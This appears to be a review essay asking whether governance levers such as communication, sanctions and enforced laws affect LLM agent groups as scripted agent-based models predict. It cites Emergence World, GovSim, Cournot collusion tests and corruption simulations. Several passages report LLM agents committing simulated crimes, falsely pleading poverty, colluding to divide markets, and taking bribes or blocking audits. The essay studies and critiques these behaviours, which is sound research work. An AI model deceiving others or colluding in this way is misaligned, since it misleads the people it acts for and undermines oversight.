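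The contest had five settings. In one, friends try to meet at the same pub although they prefer different ones and some pubs close unexpectedly. In the others, fruit merchants haggle, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reality show alternates free conversation with rounds in which contestants commit to a decision by choosing from a fixed set of options, as in a scripted simulation.

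The organisers also wrote a background population that included naive altruists, stubborn characters and characters that cooperate only if others do. Copies of the submitted agent were the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, with background characters making up the rest. Resident scenarios test whether the agent's way of cooperating can survive the arrival of outsiders, and visitor scenarios test whether the agent can fit in as an outsider. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory and from Melting Pot, an earlier contest for learning agents, so a measuring method did transfer from older kinds of agent to LLM agents.

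Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from 14 that they had not seen. Smith and colleagues put each score on a scale from 0, the lowest possible in that scenario, to 1, the highest, and ranked the agents with the Elo system used in chess. The average score was 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent", which was also an LLM agent, not a payoff formula. The organisers deliberately included some uncooperative partners, and an agent with such partners may have had no way to reach 1, so the average does not mean that agents took 43 per cent of their chances to cooperate.

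Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it seemed to require. Five labels each lowered an agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, and discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means getting others to keep to a norm. In a further analysis, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

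These weaknesses are plausible but hard to confirm with only five settings. Every setting except haggling has the persuasion label, so the penalty for persuasion largely reflects the difference between haggling and the other four. Haggling may be easier for other reasons, such as having a clear price to agree on.

If the weaknesses are real, they matter for many scripted models. For example, a modeller might assume that a worker joins a strike once a third of the others have joined, so that a few committed strikers can set off a chain reaction. If LLM agents argue badly for the strike, the chain reaction might never start, even with the same payoffs.

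### Why familiar partners are a poor guide

Several teams told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. An invented version of the pub problem shows how this can happen. An agent gets 1 point for meeting a friend at its own favourite pub, 0.6 for meeting at the friend's favourite and nothing for drinking alone. If the practice partners always give way after one request, the agent's designer will find that insisting earns 1 point every night. But an agent built to insist will earn nothing with a stubborn partner, when giving way would have earned 0.6.

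The Q-learners of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had the same problem, losing most of their high prices when paired with partners from other training runs. The contest is weaker evidence, because the hidden scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players, and Smith and colleagues don't give figures for the drop. Still, anyone who fits a script to LLM agents should check which partners those agents had, because a script that matches the agents' behavior in one population may only have captured how they respond to that population.

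### Strategies that a language model writes in advance

Smallville's 25 agents needed an LLM call for almost everything they did, which makes large groups expensive to simulate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided most of this cost by asking LLMs for strategies instead of individual decisions. Each LLM described a strategy for a game in ordinary language, then turned the description into code. The game could then run without an LLM. The strategy could still react to other players, but only in the ways its code allowed.

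Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that served the group, and half used words such as "selfish" to ask for one that served the agent itself. An agent that follows one of these strategies is between a scripted agent and an LLM agent, because it follows a written rule but an LLM wrote the rule. Researchers can read the rule before using it and run it thousands of times.

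The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, the pool is doubled and shared equally, as in Li and Shirado's. In the collective-risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much. Players never communicate, and they see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

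Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose an LLM and one of the two attitudes. Users sometimes copied another user's choice, and were more likely to if that user had earned more. The table shows average results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare measured from the lowest possible total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

| Game | Users with a group-minded prompt, groups of 4 → 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 → 64 |
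|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% → 11% | 65% → 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% → 9% | 57% → 23% |
| Common pool | 56% → 19% | 91% → 15% |

Selfish prompts took over in large groups and welfare collapsed. The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is no better than the other two results, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24 per cent. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when contributions fall just short of the threshold and are wasted.

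It is unclear how much of this is due to the LLMs, because the payoffs alone favor the same result. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Chance also protects cooperation in small groups. If half the users have group-minded prompts, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of those users and do very well, while a group of 64 will practically never do so. A population of simple scripts that always cooperate or always defect would face the same pressures. Willis and colleagues plotted such scripts for reference but did not run the copying process on them, which would have been very easy and would have shown what the LLM-written strategies added.

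The LLMs differed in how they interpreted "selfish", which a rational-agent script would not have shown. In the public goods game, groups made up only of GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the lowest possible total. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more until the last round, and groups of them did fairly well. In the common-pool game, however, Gemini's groups of 64 reached only 50 per cent of the possible welfare even when every strategy was group-minded, while Claude's and GPT's groups did well.

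It is also unclear whether an LLM acts on the strategy it writes, because GPT-4 did not act on its own correct predictions in the Battle of the Sexes. A researcher could test this by having the same LLM play some four-player games round by round and counting how often its moves match those of the code it wrote.

### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, runs few agents but for much longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares five towns of ten agents over up to 15 days. Every town had the same roles, laws and starting resources, and agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and trading. They needed energy to live and credits to restore it. Only the LLM differed between towns, and all four LLMs were cheaper models, not their developers' best. The crime totals in the table count punches,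 thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| LLM | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days, amid fights and fires. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke the law, and their town would have ranked second best on crime alone, but they died within a week because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive.

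The agents in Claude's town were not entirely honest either. They passed laws that added 32 articles to the constitution, but Akkil and colleagues also found 18 messages, more than in any other town, in which agents begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's accounts showed that they had some to spend.

For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352, and neither source explains the discrepancy. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and published one representative run of each. They report that the broad outcome was the same in every repeat but that the figures varied. The difference between a town that survives and one that dies out is therefore more reliable than the difference between 683 crimes and 352. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town with Grok agents and found large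 variation between runs with identical rules.

### Did the tools invite the crimes?

An agent in Emergence World can act only through a long, fixed list of tools, which includes punching, intimidating, stealing and burning down buildings. The arson tool's description tells agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which could be read as an instruction to play a role. Each agent also has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching among the ways to restore it, just before warning that violence is a crime. Some roles also encourage aggression. The "conflict mediator" is supposed to create conflict, and its instructions mention physical confrontations.

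The crimes may therefore show how LLM agents behave when offered these tools and roles more than how they behave in general. This objection seems right about the level of crime, since a town without an arson tool would have had no arson, and no company would give its purchasing agent a tool for assaulting suppliers. It is less convincing about the differences between towns, since Claude had the same options and committed no crimes. But these results cannot show whether the same differences would appear with temptations that real agents face, such as hiding a mistake from a customer.

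The roles also complicate the finding that attracted the most attention. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, while Claude agents went from no crimes to a few. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none was the conflict mediator or the resource strategist, both of whom were heavily involved in the early fighting in the Grok town. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, so role or circumstance evidently matters a lot even when the LLM is the same. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

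Claude's lapse in the mixed town is also easy to explain as retaliation, without assuming a general drift in its values. A Gemini agent burned down one Claude agent's home twice, and the Claude agent then threatened it and stole from it twice. Tit for tat, one of the oldest scripted strategies in the field, would have retaliated after the first fire.

### What a scripted town would add

Smallville and Emergence World show that LLM agents do things a modeller might not think to include. Agents in these simulations declined invitations because they had other plans, claimed to be poor when they had money in the bank, and wrote their own laws. A researcher who finds such behaviour can add it to a scripted simulation, and one recorded case is enough to show that LLM agents can behave that way.

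One case is not enough to show that the behaviour changed the group outcome. Lee and colleagues warn that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society grows more complex. A scripted version of the same town would help to identify them. The simplest scripted agents would act at random, like Gode and Sunder's traders. Three of roughly 120 tools count as crimes, so agents choosing tools at random would attempt a crime in about 2.5 per cent of their actions, or about 4 per cent if they could use only the 70 or so tools that don't depend on special conditions. Some attempts would fail because nobody was nearby. The actual rates were 5.3 per cent in the Gemini town, 4.6 per cent in the Grok town, 0.4 per cent in the GPT-5-mini town and zero in the Claude town. By this rough measure, how rarely the GPT-5-mini and Claude agents used the criminal tools may be more striking than how often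 the Gemini and Grok agents did.

A slightly better script would have each agent recharge when its energy was low, steal when it had no credits and hit back when attacked. If ten such agents also died out within four days, researchers could explain the collapse of the Grok town without referring to language or personality. If they survived, something missing from the script probably mattered, and researchers could add features one at a time to find out what.

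Even then, the comparison would cover outcomes and mechanisms but not the effects of governance, because all five towns started with the same laws and the Concordia contest varied partners and settings but not taxes, audits or penalties. To test a governance measure, such as a fine for theft that the program collects automatically, researchers would have to run both the scripted town and the LLM town with and without it. Akkil and colleagues have published their prompts and records of the agents' tool calls, so the scripted agents could at least start out stealing and retaliating as often as the LLM agents did on the first day.

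## Do communication, sanctions and enforcement govern LLM groups as scripted models predict?

Researchers have added and removed communication, information and penalties in studies of shared resources, such as a fishery or pasture that everyone in the group can use and that overuse destroys. Unlike Emergence World, these studies can therefore show what a law or a penalty does.

### What scripted models predict

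Most of the LLM studies below use the same equation. Let S be the tons of fish in a lake at the start of a month and H the group's total catch. The remaining fish double, up to the 100 tons that the lake can hold:

next month's S = min(100, 2 × (S − H))

Five fishers who catch 10 tons each leave 50 tons, which double to 100, so they can keep fishing at that rate forever. If each catches 11 tons, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tons at the start of the next three months, and the fishers empty the lake in the fourth month. By then they have caught a total of 195 tons, whereas at 10 tons each they would have caught 200 and still had a full lake.

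A selfish fisher still has a reason to take the eleventh ton. The group then has to catch 2 tons less the next month to refill the lake, but if all five share the cut, the fisher gains a ton now and gives up only 0.4 of a ton later. A group of selfish scripted agents will therefore overfish.

Penalties can change this calculation. In a simple model of costly punishment, any fisher can give up 0.2 of a ton to fine an offender 1 ton. The fine is larger than the 0.6 of a ton the offender gains, so it deters a selfish agent that expects it. But each fisher would rather leave the punishing to someone else, and if nobody punishes, nobody is deterred. The model therefore predicts that penalties work when an authority imposes them automatically, but may fail when they depend on selfish volunteers.

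People often manage shared resources better than selfish scripted agents do, especially if they can talk. Janssen, DeCaro and Lee (2022), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Interaction between Inequality, Trust, and Communication*, tried to reproduce this with rule-based agents. They modelled an experiment in which groups of four people collected tokens from a grid. New tokens grew faster next to existing ones. The groups played three rounds in silence, three with a chat before and during each round, and three more in silence.

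Each scripted agent has a level of trust, T, between 0 and 1. When it reaches a token, it takes it with probability

p × (1 − α × T)

Trust falls during a round if the agent sees unequal earnings. Before each round with a chat, it rises by θ × (1 − T), where T is current trust. In the version Janssen and colleagues fitted to the human data, p is 0.38, α is 0.97, θ is 0.93 and trust starts at 0.35. With those values, a single chat at the start would raise trust to 0.95 and cut the chance of taking a token from 25 to 3 per cent. In the best fit, 75 per cent of agents followed this rule, 16 per cent were selfish and 9 per cent always cooperated.

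The model by Janssen and colleagues reproduced the rise in harvests when people could chat and the slow decline afterwards. But communication helps in this model because a rule raises trust whenever agents communicate, whatever they talk about. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the content of the conversations.

The model's less obvious prediction is that more monitoring could help one group and harm another. In the silent rounds, agents that could see only a small area around them noticed less inequality, so trust lasted longer and they used the resource more sustainably. Once agents could communicate, however, poor visibility made it harder to reach the best results.

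### The fishery, the pasture and the river

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation) around the lake equation. Five agents, all using the same LLM, privately choose their catches each month. The program then reveals each agent's catch, and the agents talk. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios use the same mathematics but describe shepherds grazing sheep on a common pasture and factory owners polluting a river.

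The study tested 15 LLMs, which are now far behind current models. Only two of the 45 combinations of model and scenario survived the full year in all five runs, and most of the others collapsed every time. Eight models emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run, as a group of very greedy scripts would. The table shows how often the four best models survived the year.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
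|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% |

A script that used only the numbers would get the same results in all three scenarios. Five runs are too few to distinguish 60 from 80 per cent reliably, but GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run and no pasture run, which is unlikely to be chance. A script fitted to its behaviour in the fishery would have predicted its pasture results badly.

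### What communication adds

When Piatti and colleagues stopped these four models from communicating, overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent. The scripted model of trust predicts a change in the same direction. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because Janssen and colleagues used a different resource and measured tokens collected, and nobody has run their scripted agents in GovSim.

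The order of moves also limits what communication can do. Agents first talk after their first catch, which was too late for the eight language models that emptied the lake in the first month. A scripted model with the same order of moves would have predicted that talking could not prevent a first-month collapse, however much it raised trust.

Conversation may also have helped the language model agents in a different way, mainly by giving them a catch limit, whereas in the scripted model it helps by increasing trust. Negotiation made up 54 per cent of the language model agents' messages and sharing information 45 per cent. Only 1 per cent were excuses or attempts to punish someone. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. When researchers asked the models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the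 time.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers saw considering what would happen if everyone acted alike as a form of moral reasoning, but the sentence also gives each agent the limit, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested other kinds of moral prompt and found that the improvement came mainly from the number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

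The sustainability game also had fewer collapses when agents could communicate by declaring whom they would attack. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues report that an earlier LLM version of the game gave results in line with the scripted versions. But those agents couldn't talk to each other, and most of their prompts told them which strategy to follow.

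### Repeating GovSim with other models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario three times for each of eight models. The same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. Of the models it added, DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake full and GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month, with each agent catching exactly 20 tons.

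Groups of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three or four, the lake's fish stock collapsed almost at once. After the first conversation, GPT-4o-mini agents in groups with a DeepSeek majority cut their catches to sustainable levels.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this apparent social tipping point. If each GPT-4o-mini agent first takes 20 tons and each DeepSeek agent takes 10, one GPT-4o-mini agent leaves the group with 80 tons at the start of the second month, two leave it with 60, three with 40 and four with 20. Each additional GPT-4o-mini agent therefore shrinks the stock before anyone can object. A script could have predicted this pattern from the agents' first catches alone.

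Changing the story had an even larger effect. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where rubbish piles up and residents have to spend time removing it, a scenario they describe as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tried in both, three survived every run in the fishery and eight in the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that the weaker models tend to choose large numbers, which would empty a lake but clean a house. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery, so large numbers are probably not the whole explanation.

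Silverio and colleagues found that some recent small models can sustain the fishery, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The original finding that only the largest models could do so is therefore out of date.

Poor reasoning seems a weaker explanation for the collapses now than it did in 2024. Models that did well that year on four tests of reasoning about the resource also survived longer, and one of the tests accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and o3, in a commons where some agents had more power than others. Several models, such as o4-mini, were nearly perfect on some reasoning tests but still had lower survival times than others, so an agent can evidently work out the sustainable catch without keeping to it.

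### When the agents write the laws

In GovSim, an agent that breaks an agreement faces nothing worse than complaints. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents pass laws that the program enforces. An agent proposes a law as a short piece of Python code, the program tests it and previews its effects for the others, and the agents vote. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move money or expel a member. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round, and any agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings must leave for good.

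Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. In a lake that could hold 100 tons, 52.5 per cent of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75 per cent of groups with laws. The direction of this difference matches the scripted models' prediction that enforced limits protect the resource. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21).

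The laws did not help when the lake shrank. In the harshest version, its capacity fell to 56 tons, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. A selfish scripted voter should support expelling someone else to avoid a shortage that could ruin everyone, so a bill to expel one agent would pass by four votes to one.

The LLM agents often proposed such bills but passed only 3.4 per cent of them in this version. Only one of the 40 groups with laws survived without starvation. The scripted prediction fails here at the vote, before the law can have any effect. The comparison uses the same environment, although the scripted votes were calculated rather than simulated.

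Voting was only one of the obstacles. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion bill passed, but the share of groups that survived without starvation rose only to 15 per cent. Some expulsions probably came too late. Across the runs with expulsions, all seven groups that expelled someone in the first three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. These numbers are small, and groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway.

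Rehm then took one law from a run and asked the models to vote on different versions of it. When the law would expel an agent at once, so that the preview named the victim, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when it would expel someone only in a future crisis. A scripted voter might also prefer the second version, since the crisis might never come. But in a separate test with a fixed law and a fixed situation, changing one sentence of the prompt moved agents' support for their own expulsion from 2.5 to 91 per cent, which a script that calculates payoffs could not have predicted.

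Groups that started with money had less need to expel members. Eleven of the 40 groups given a reserve of 100 units survived without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Agents still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, and they proposed hardly any expulsions. For these agents, the reserve, which spared them from choosing a victim, worked better than the power to expel.

### A written ban and an enforced one

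In scripted models, agents usually either always obey a rule, because the modeller has removed the forbidden action, or compare the gain from breaking it with the expected penalty. SWARM's agents did neither, because their scripts ignored penalties. LLM agents can also read a rule, agree with it and still break it.

*Institutional AI* compared a written ban with an enforced one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each specialising in a different product. Suppose there are two firms and two products, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 100 minus its total output. Each firm earns about 2,222 if they compete in both markets, but 2,500 if each takes one market and produces 50 units.

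A script that always obeys bans would stop dividing the market as soon as one appeared. A script that weighs penalties would keep dividing the market under a ban with no penalty, but would switch to competing once the expected fine exceeded 278, the difference in profit between dividing the market and competing.

The experiment had three conditions with 90 runs each, spread over six pairs of LLMs. Three pairs used the same model twice and three used two different models. In the first condition, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their prompts included a fixed ban on collusion. In the third, a public document set out which conduct was legal, the sanctions for breaking the rules and how a firm could return to good standing. A program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, applied the sanctions and kept a permanent log.

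The researchers scored collusion in tiers, based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the markets became. The average tier was 3.1 without restraints and 1.8 with enforcement. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs (45) to 5.6 per cent (5). The written ban made no reliable difference.

These results agree in direction with the script that weighs penalties and contradict the one that always obeys. But an always-obedient script would have been a better predictor in Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, where an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices far below the competitive level. The two experiments used different markets, models and wordings, so it's hard to say why one instruction worked and the other didn't. A modeller can't safely assume that LLM agents will obey a written rule or that they will ignore it.

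The program did not alter the firms' output decisions, so the fall in collusion must have come from the firms' own behaviour. They may not have been responding to the size of the sanctions, though, because the enforced condition also gave them a longer, more detailed text and news of actual cases. Rerunning that condition with the same text but no sanctions would show how much the text contributed, and doubling the sanctions would show whether the firms weigh the amount. Comparing the size of the effect with a scripted prediction would also require running scripted firms that weigh penalties in the same market, which the experiment did not do.

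### Corruption under three forms of government

Governance also includes who holds power and who checks it. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) used Concordia to simulate governments in which each LLM agent plays an institution, such as a treasury or parliament. It compared three invented templates. The "communist" one concentrates power in the executive, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "federal" one separates the branches of government.

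Another LLM checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, fraud and blocking an audit. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed the thresholds for severity and confidence. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, with 8 to 12 runs per combination.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
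| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, unless the model is saturated, meaning that nearly every run fails under every government.

The table supports this conclusion for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Averaged over those two models, the failure rate ranges from 20 per cent under the socialist template to 78 per cent under the federal one, a gap of 58 points. Averaged over the three templates, it is 64 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 43 per cent for Claude, a gap of only 21 points. But when the smallest Qwen model, which is also below saturation, is included, the gaps are about equal, at 45 points between templates and 43 between models. The individual figures are also very uncertain because there were so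 few runs. For example, Claude's failure rate of 10 per cent under the socialist template has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 44.5 per cent.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru argue that saturation occurs because a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure. This seems unlikely, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average failure rate in the table despite being far more capable than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

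The scoring method is a better explanation. If the segments were spread evenly over the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156. If 1 per cent of segments contained an abuse, independently of each other, 79 per cent of runs would fail. At 3 per cent, 99 per cent would. A government that cut abuses from 3 to 1 per cent of segments would therefore lower the failure rate by only 20 percentage points, and one that cut them from 9 to 3 per cent would hardly change it. Counting the abuses in each run would help show whether structure still matters for the saturated models.

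The same method makes the judge's mistakes more serious. In a check of 200 segments, people agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's flags, and the judge found 74 per cent of the segments that people considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer from this that their failure rates are slightly too low. That may be true for single segments, but one false alarm among 156 segments is enough to fail a run with no corruption.

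It is also unclear which part of a government affected the results. The templates differ in their roles, economies and number of agents (21 to 28), so they don't isolate the effect of any one feature. In a further test with GPT-5 mini, removing the political labels left a broadly similar pattern of failures, so the labels alone probably don't explain the results. The paper also says that light safeguards, including a charter against bribes and collusion, helped in some settings. However, its table of follow-up tests lists the comparison with and without the charter as not run.

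Nobody has run scripted officials under these templates, so there is no scripted result to compare with the Claude agents' results, in either direction or size. A simple scripted official might take a bribe whenever it was worth more than the expected punishment. Such an official would probably be most honest under the federal template, which has separate branches, an audit office and two levels of courts. The Claude agents, however, had the highest failure rate under that template of the three.

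## How can one test whether a particular result will transfer?

Neither the SWARM tests nor the study of corrupt officials compared a lever's effect on scripted agents with its effect on LLM agents. Researchers can make that comparison for a particular lever, and methods for comparing two simulations existed long before LLM agents.

### Docking two simulations

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) checked whether two simulations written by different people could produce the same results. They called this process docking.

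One of the two was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Villages on a square grid each have five attributes, such as dress or language, and each attribute starts with one of 15 values, chosen at random. In each step, the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first village copies the neighbour's value for another attribute. Villages with a lot in common therefore influence each other more. A run ends when every pair of neighbours has either everything or nothing in common. Axelrod had found, surprisingly, that the number of separate cultures left at the end first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

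Axtell and colleagues put this copying rule into Sugarscape and switched off movement. The results were statistically indistinguishable from Axelrod's in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's program left 16.25 cultures on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. They traced the difference to the order of moves. Axelrod's program drew the next village at random every time, while Sugarscape went through a shuffled list, so every village acted once per round. When they changed the order in Sugarscape, all 12 comparisons matched. The work took about 60 hours.

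Docking also made it possible to change one feature at a time. When the agents in Sugarscape could move around, the average number of cultures fell from 21.3 to 1.1.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards for saying that two models agree:

- **Numerical identity:** the models produce exactly the same numbers. Nobody should expect this if either model uses random draws.
- **Distributional equivalence:** over many runs, statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart.
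- **Relational equivalence:** the models show the same pattern, for example that an outcome falls as the population grows.

Before the change to the order of moves, the two programs failed the distributional standard on the largest grid. They still met the relational standard, because both showed fewer cultures on the 20-by-20 grid than on the 10-by-10 grid. The relational standard is usually the most useful one for comparing scripted and LLM agents. It covers the direction of a lever's effect and the ranking of several levers, and two populations can meet it even if one varies much less than the other.

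To test a prediction about transfer, a researcher has to fix the script and the prompts before comparing the results. Adjusting a model until it matches, as is done in docking, is unsuitable for this test. Axtell and colleagues kept adjusting Sugarscape until it matched Axelrod's results, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether it could reproduce them. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues did much the same when they revised their ants' prompt eight times. A match reached this way shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not what LLM agents will do with the prompts their owners give them.

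### Crossing the agents with the lever

A basic test has five steps:

1. Put both kinds of agent in the same environment, with the same information, actions, order of moves and payoffs. Code the lever into the program, so that an LLM game master can't make exceptions.
2. Choose the outcome, and decide how large a difference would matter.
3. Run both kinds of agent with the lever off and with it on, which gives four groups of runs, or cells.
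4. Repeat each cell often enough to see how much the outcome varies from run to run.
5. Repeat the whole comparison with other prompts, other LLMs and other plausible scripts.

The difference between the lever's two effects is then

D = (LLM on − LLM off) − (rule on − rule off)

If D is zero, the lever has the same effect on both kinds of agent, even if their outcomes differ.

Another useful test is to run agents that act at random, like Gode and Sunder's traders. If random agents produce the same outcome as the others, the environment is probably responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues ran random agents in a simulation of segregation in Chicago. They used LLM households and five kinds of scripted household, one of which moved at random, all under the same programmed limits on how many households could move and how many could enter each district.

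In this invented example, the outcome is the percentage of runs in which a shared resource survives.

| Agents | Lever off | Lever on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| LLM | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

D is 5 − 30 = −25 points, so the lever seems to do much less for LLM agents. With n runs in each cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends on either side of D by about

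1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n]

Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents in the same run influence each other. With 20 runs per cell, the margin of error is 43 points, so D could be anywhere from −68 to +18.

The interval for D includes zero, so the data are compatible with equal effects on scripted and LLM agents. Taken alone, the scripted effect of 30 points is just statistically significant, with a margin of error of 29, while the LLM effect of 5 points is not, with a margin of 31. It is a common mistake to conclude from such results that the lever works on scripted agents but not on LLM agents.

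Reducing the margin of error to 10 points takes about 364 runs per cell, or 728 LLM runs in total. Scripted runs are cheap, so a researcher could do 10,000 of them per cell and get the same precision with 195 LLM runs per cell. Measuring a finer outcome, such as how much of the resource was left, could reduce the number of LLM runs even more. If that amount varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 35 runs per cell would be enough.

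D can mislead when the two populations start from very different levels. If the resource already survived in 90 per cent of LLM runs without the lever, preventing every remaining collapse would add only 10 points, and D could not be higher than −20. Researchers should therefore report all four cells as well as D.

### Showing that two effects are about the same

If D had come out near zero with 20 runs per cell, the researcher still could not conclude that the effect transfers. SWARM's non-significant comparisons had the same problem. Axtell and colleagues recognised it in 1996. If failing to find a difference counts as success, researchers have an incentive to run as few simulations as possible. They suggested reversing the burden of proof and choosing a margin in advance. (Their footnote gets the hypothesis the wrong way round. To show that two models are similar, a researcher has to reject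 the claim that they differ by *more* than the margin.)

Statisticians now call this an equivalence test. The margin should come from the decision the simulation is meant to inform. Suppose a regulator will adopt the lever only if it raises survival by at least 20 points, and the scripted model predicts a rise of 30. The effect on LLM agents could then be 10 points smaller without changing the decision, so 10 points is a sensible margin.

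The researcher then calculates a 90 per cent interval for D. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the test checks each end of the margin separately, at 5 per cent. The size of the effect transfers to within the margin if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, and does not if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise, the researcher needs more runs.

This standard requires many runs. With as much variation as in the example, a study with 364 runs per cell would have only about a one in four chance of passing the test, even if D were exactly zero. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 812 runs per cell.

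A regulator who only has to choose between two levers may need far fewer runs. If the resource survives in 80 per cent of LLM runs with one lever and 50 per cent with the other, 36 runs with each lever give about an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The regulator can then check whether the same lever did better in the scripted model.

### When the wording matters more than the lever

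These calculations assume a single prompt and a single LLM. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much such choices matter. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they gave both agents a strategic persona that wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona in three versions that they treated as equivalent: a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list and a table.

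Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format of a persona hardly matters. Describing the game in moral terms tended to increase cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had little effect.

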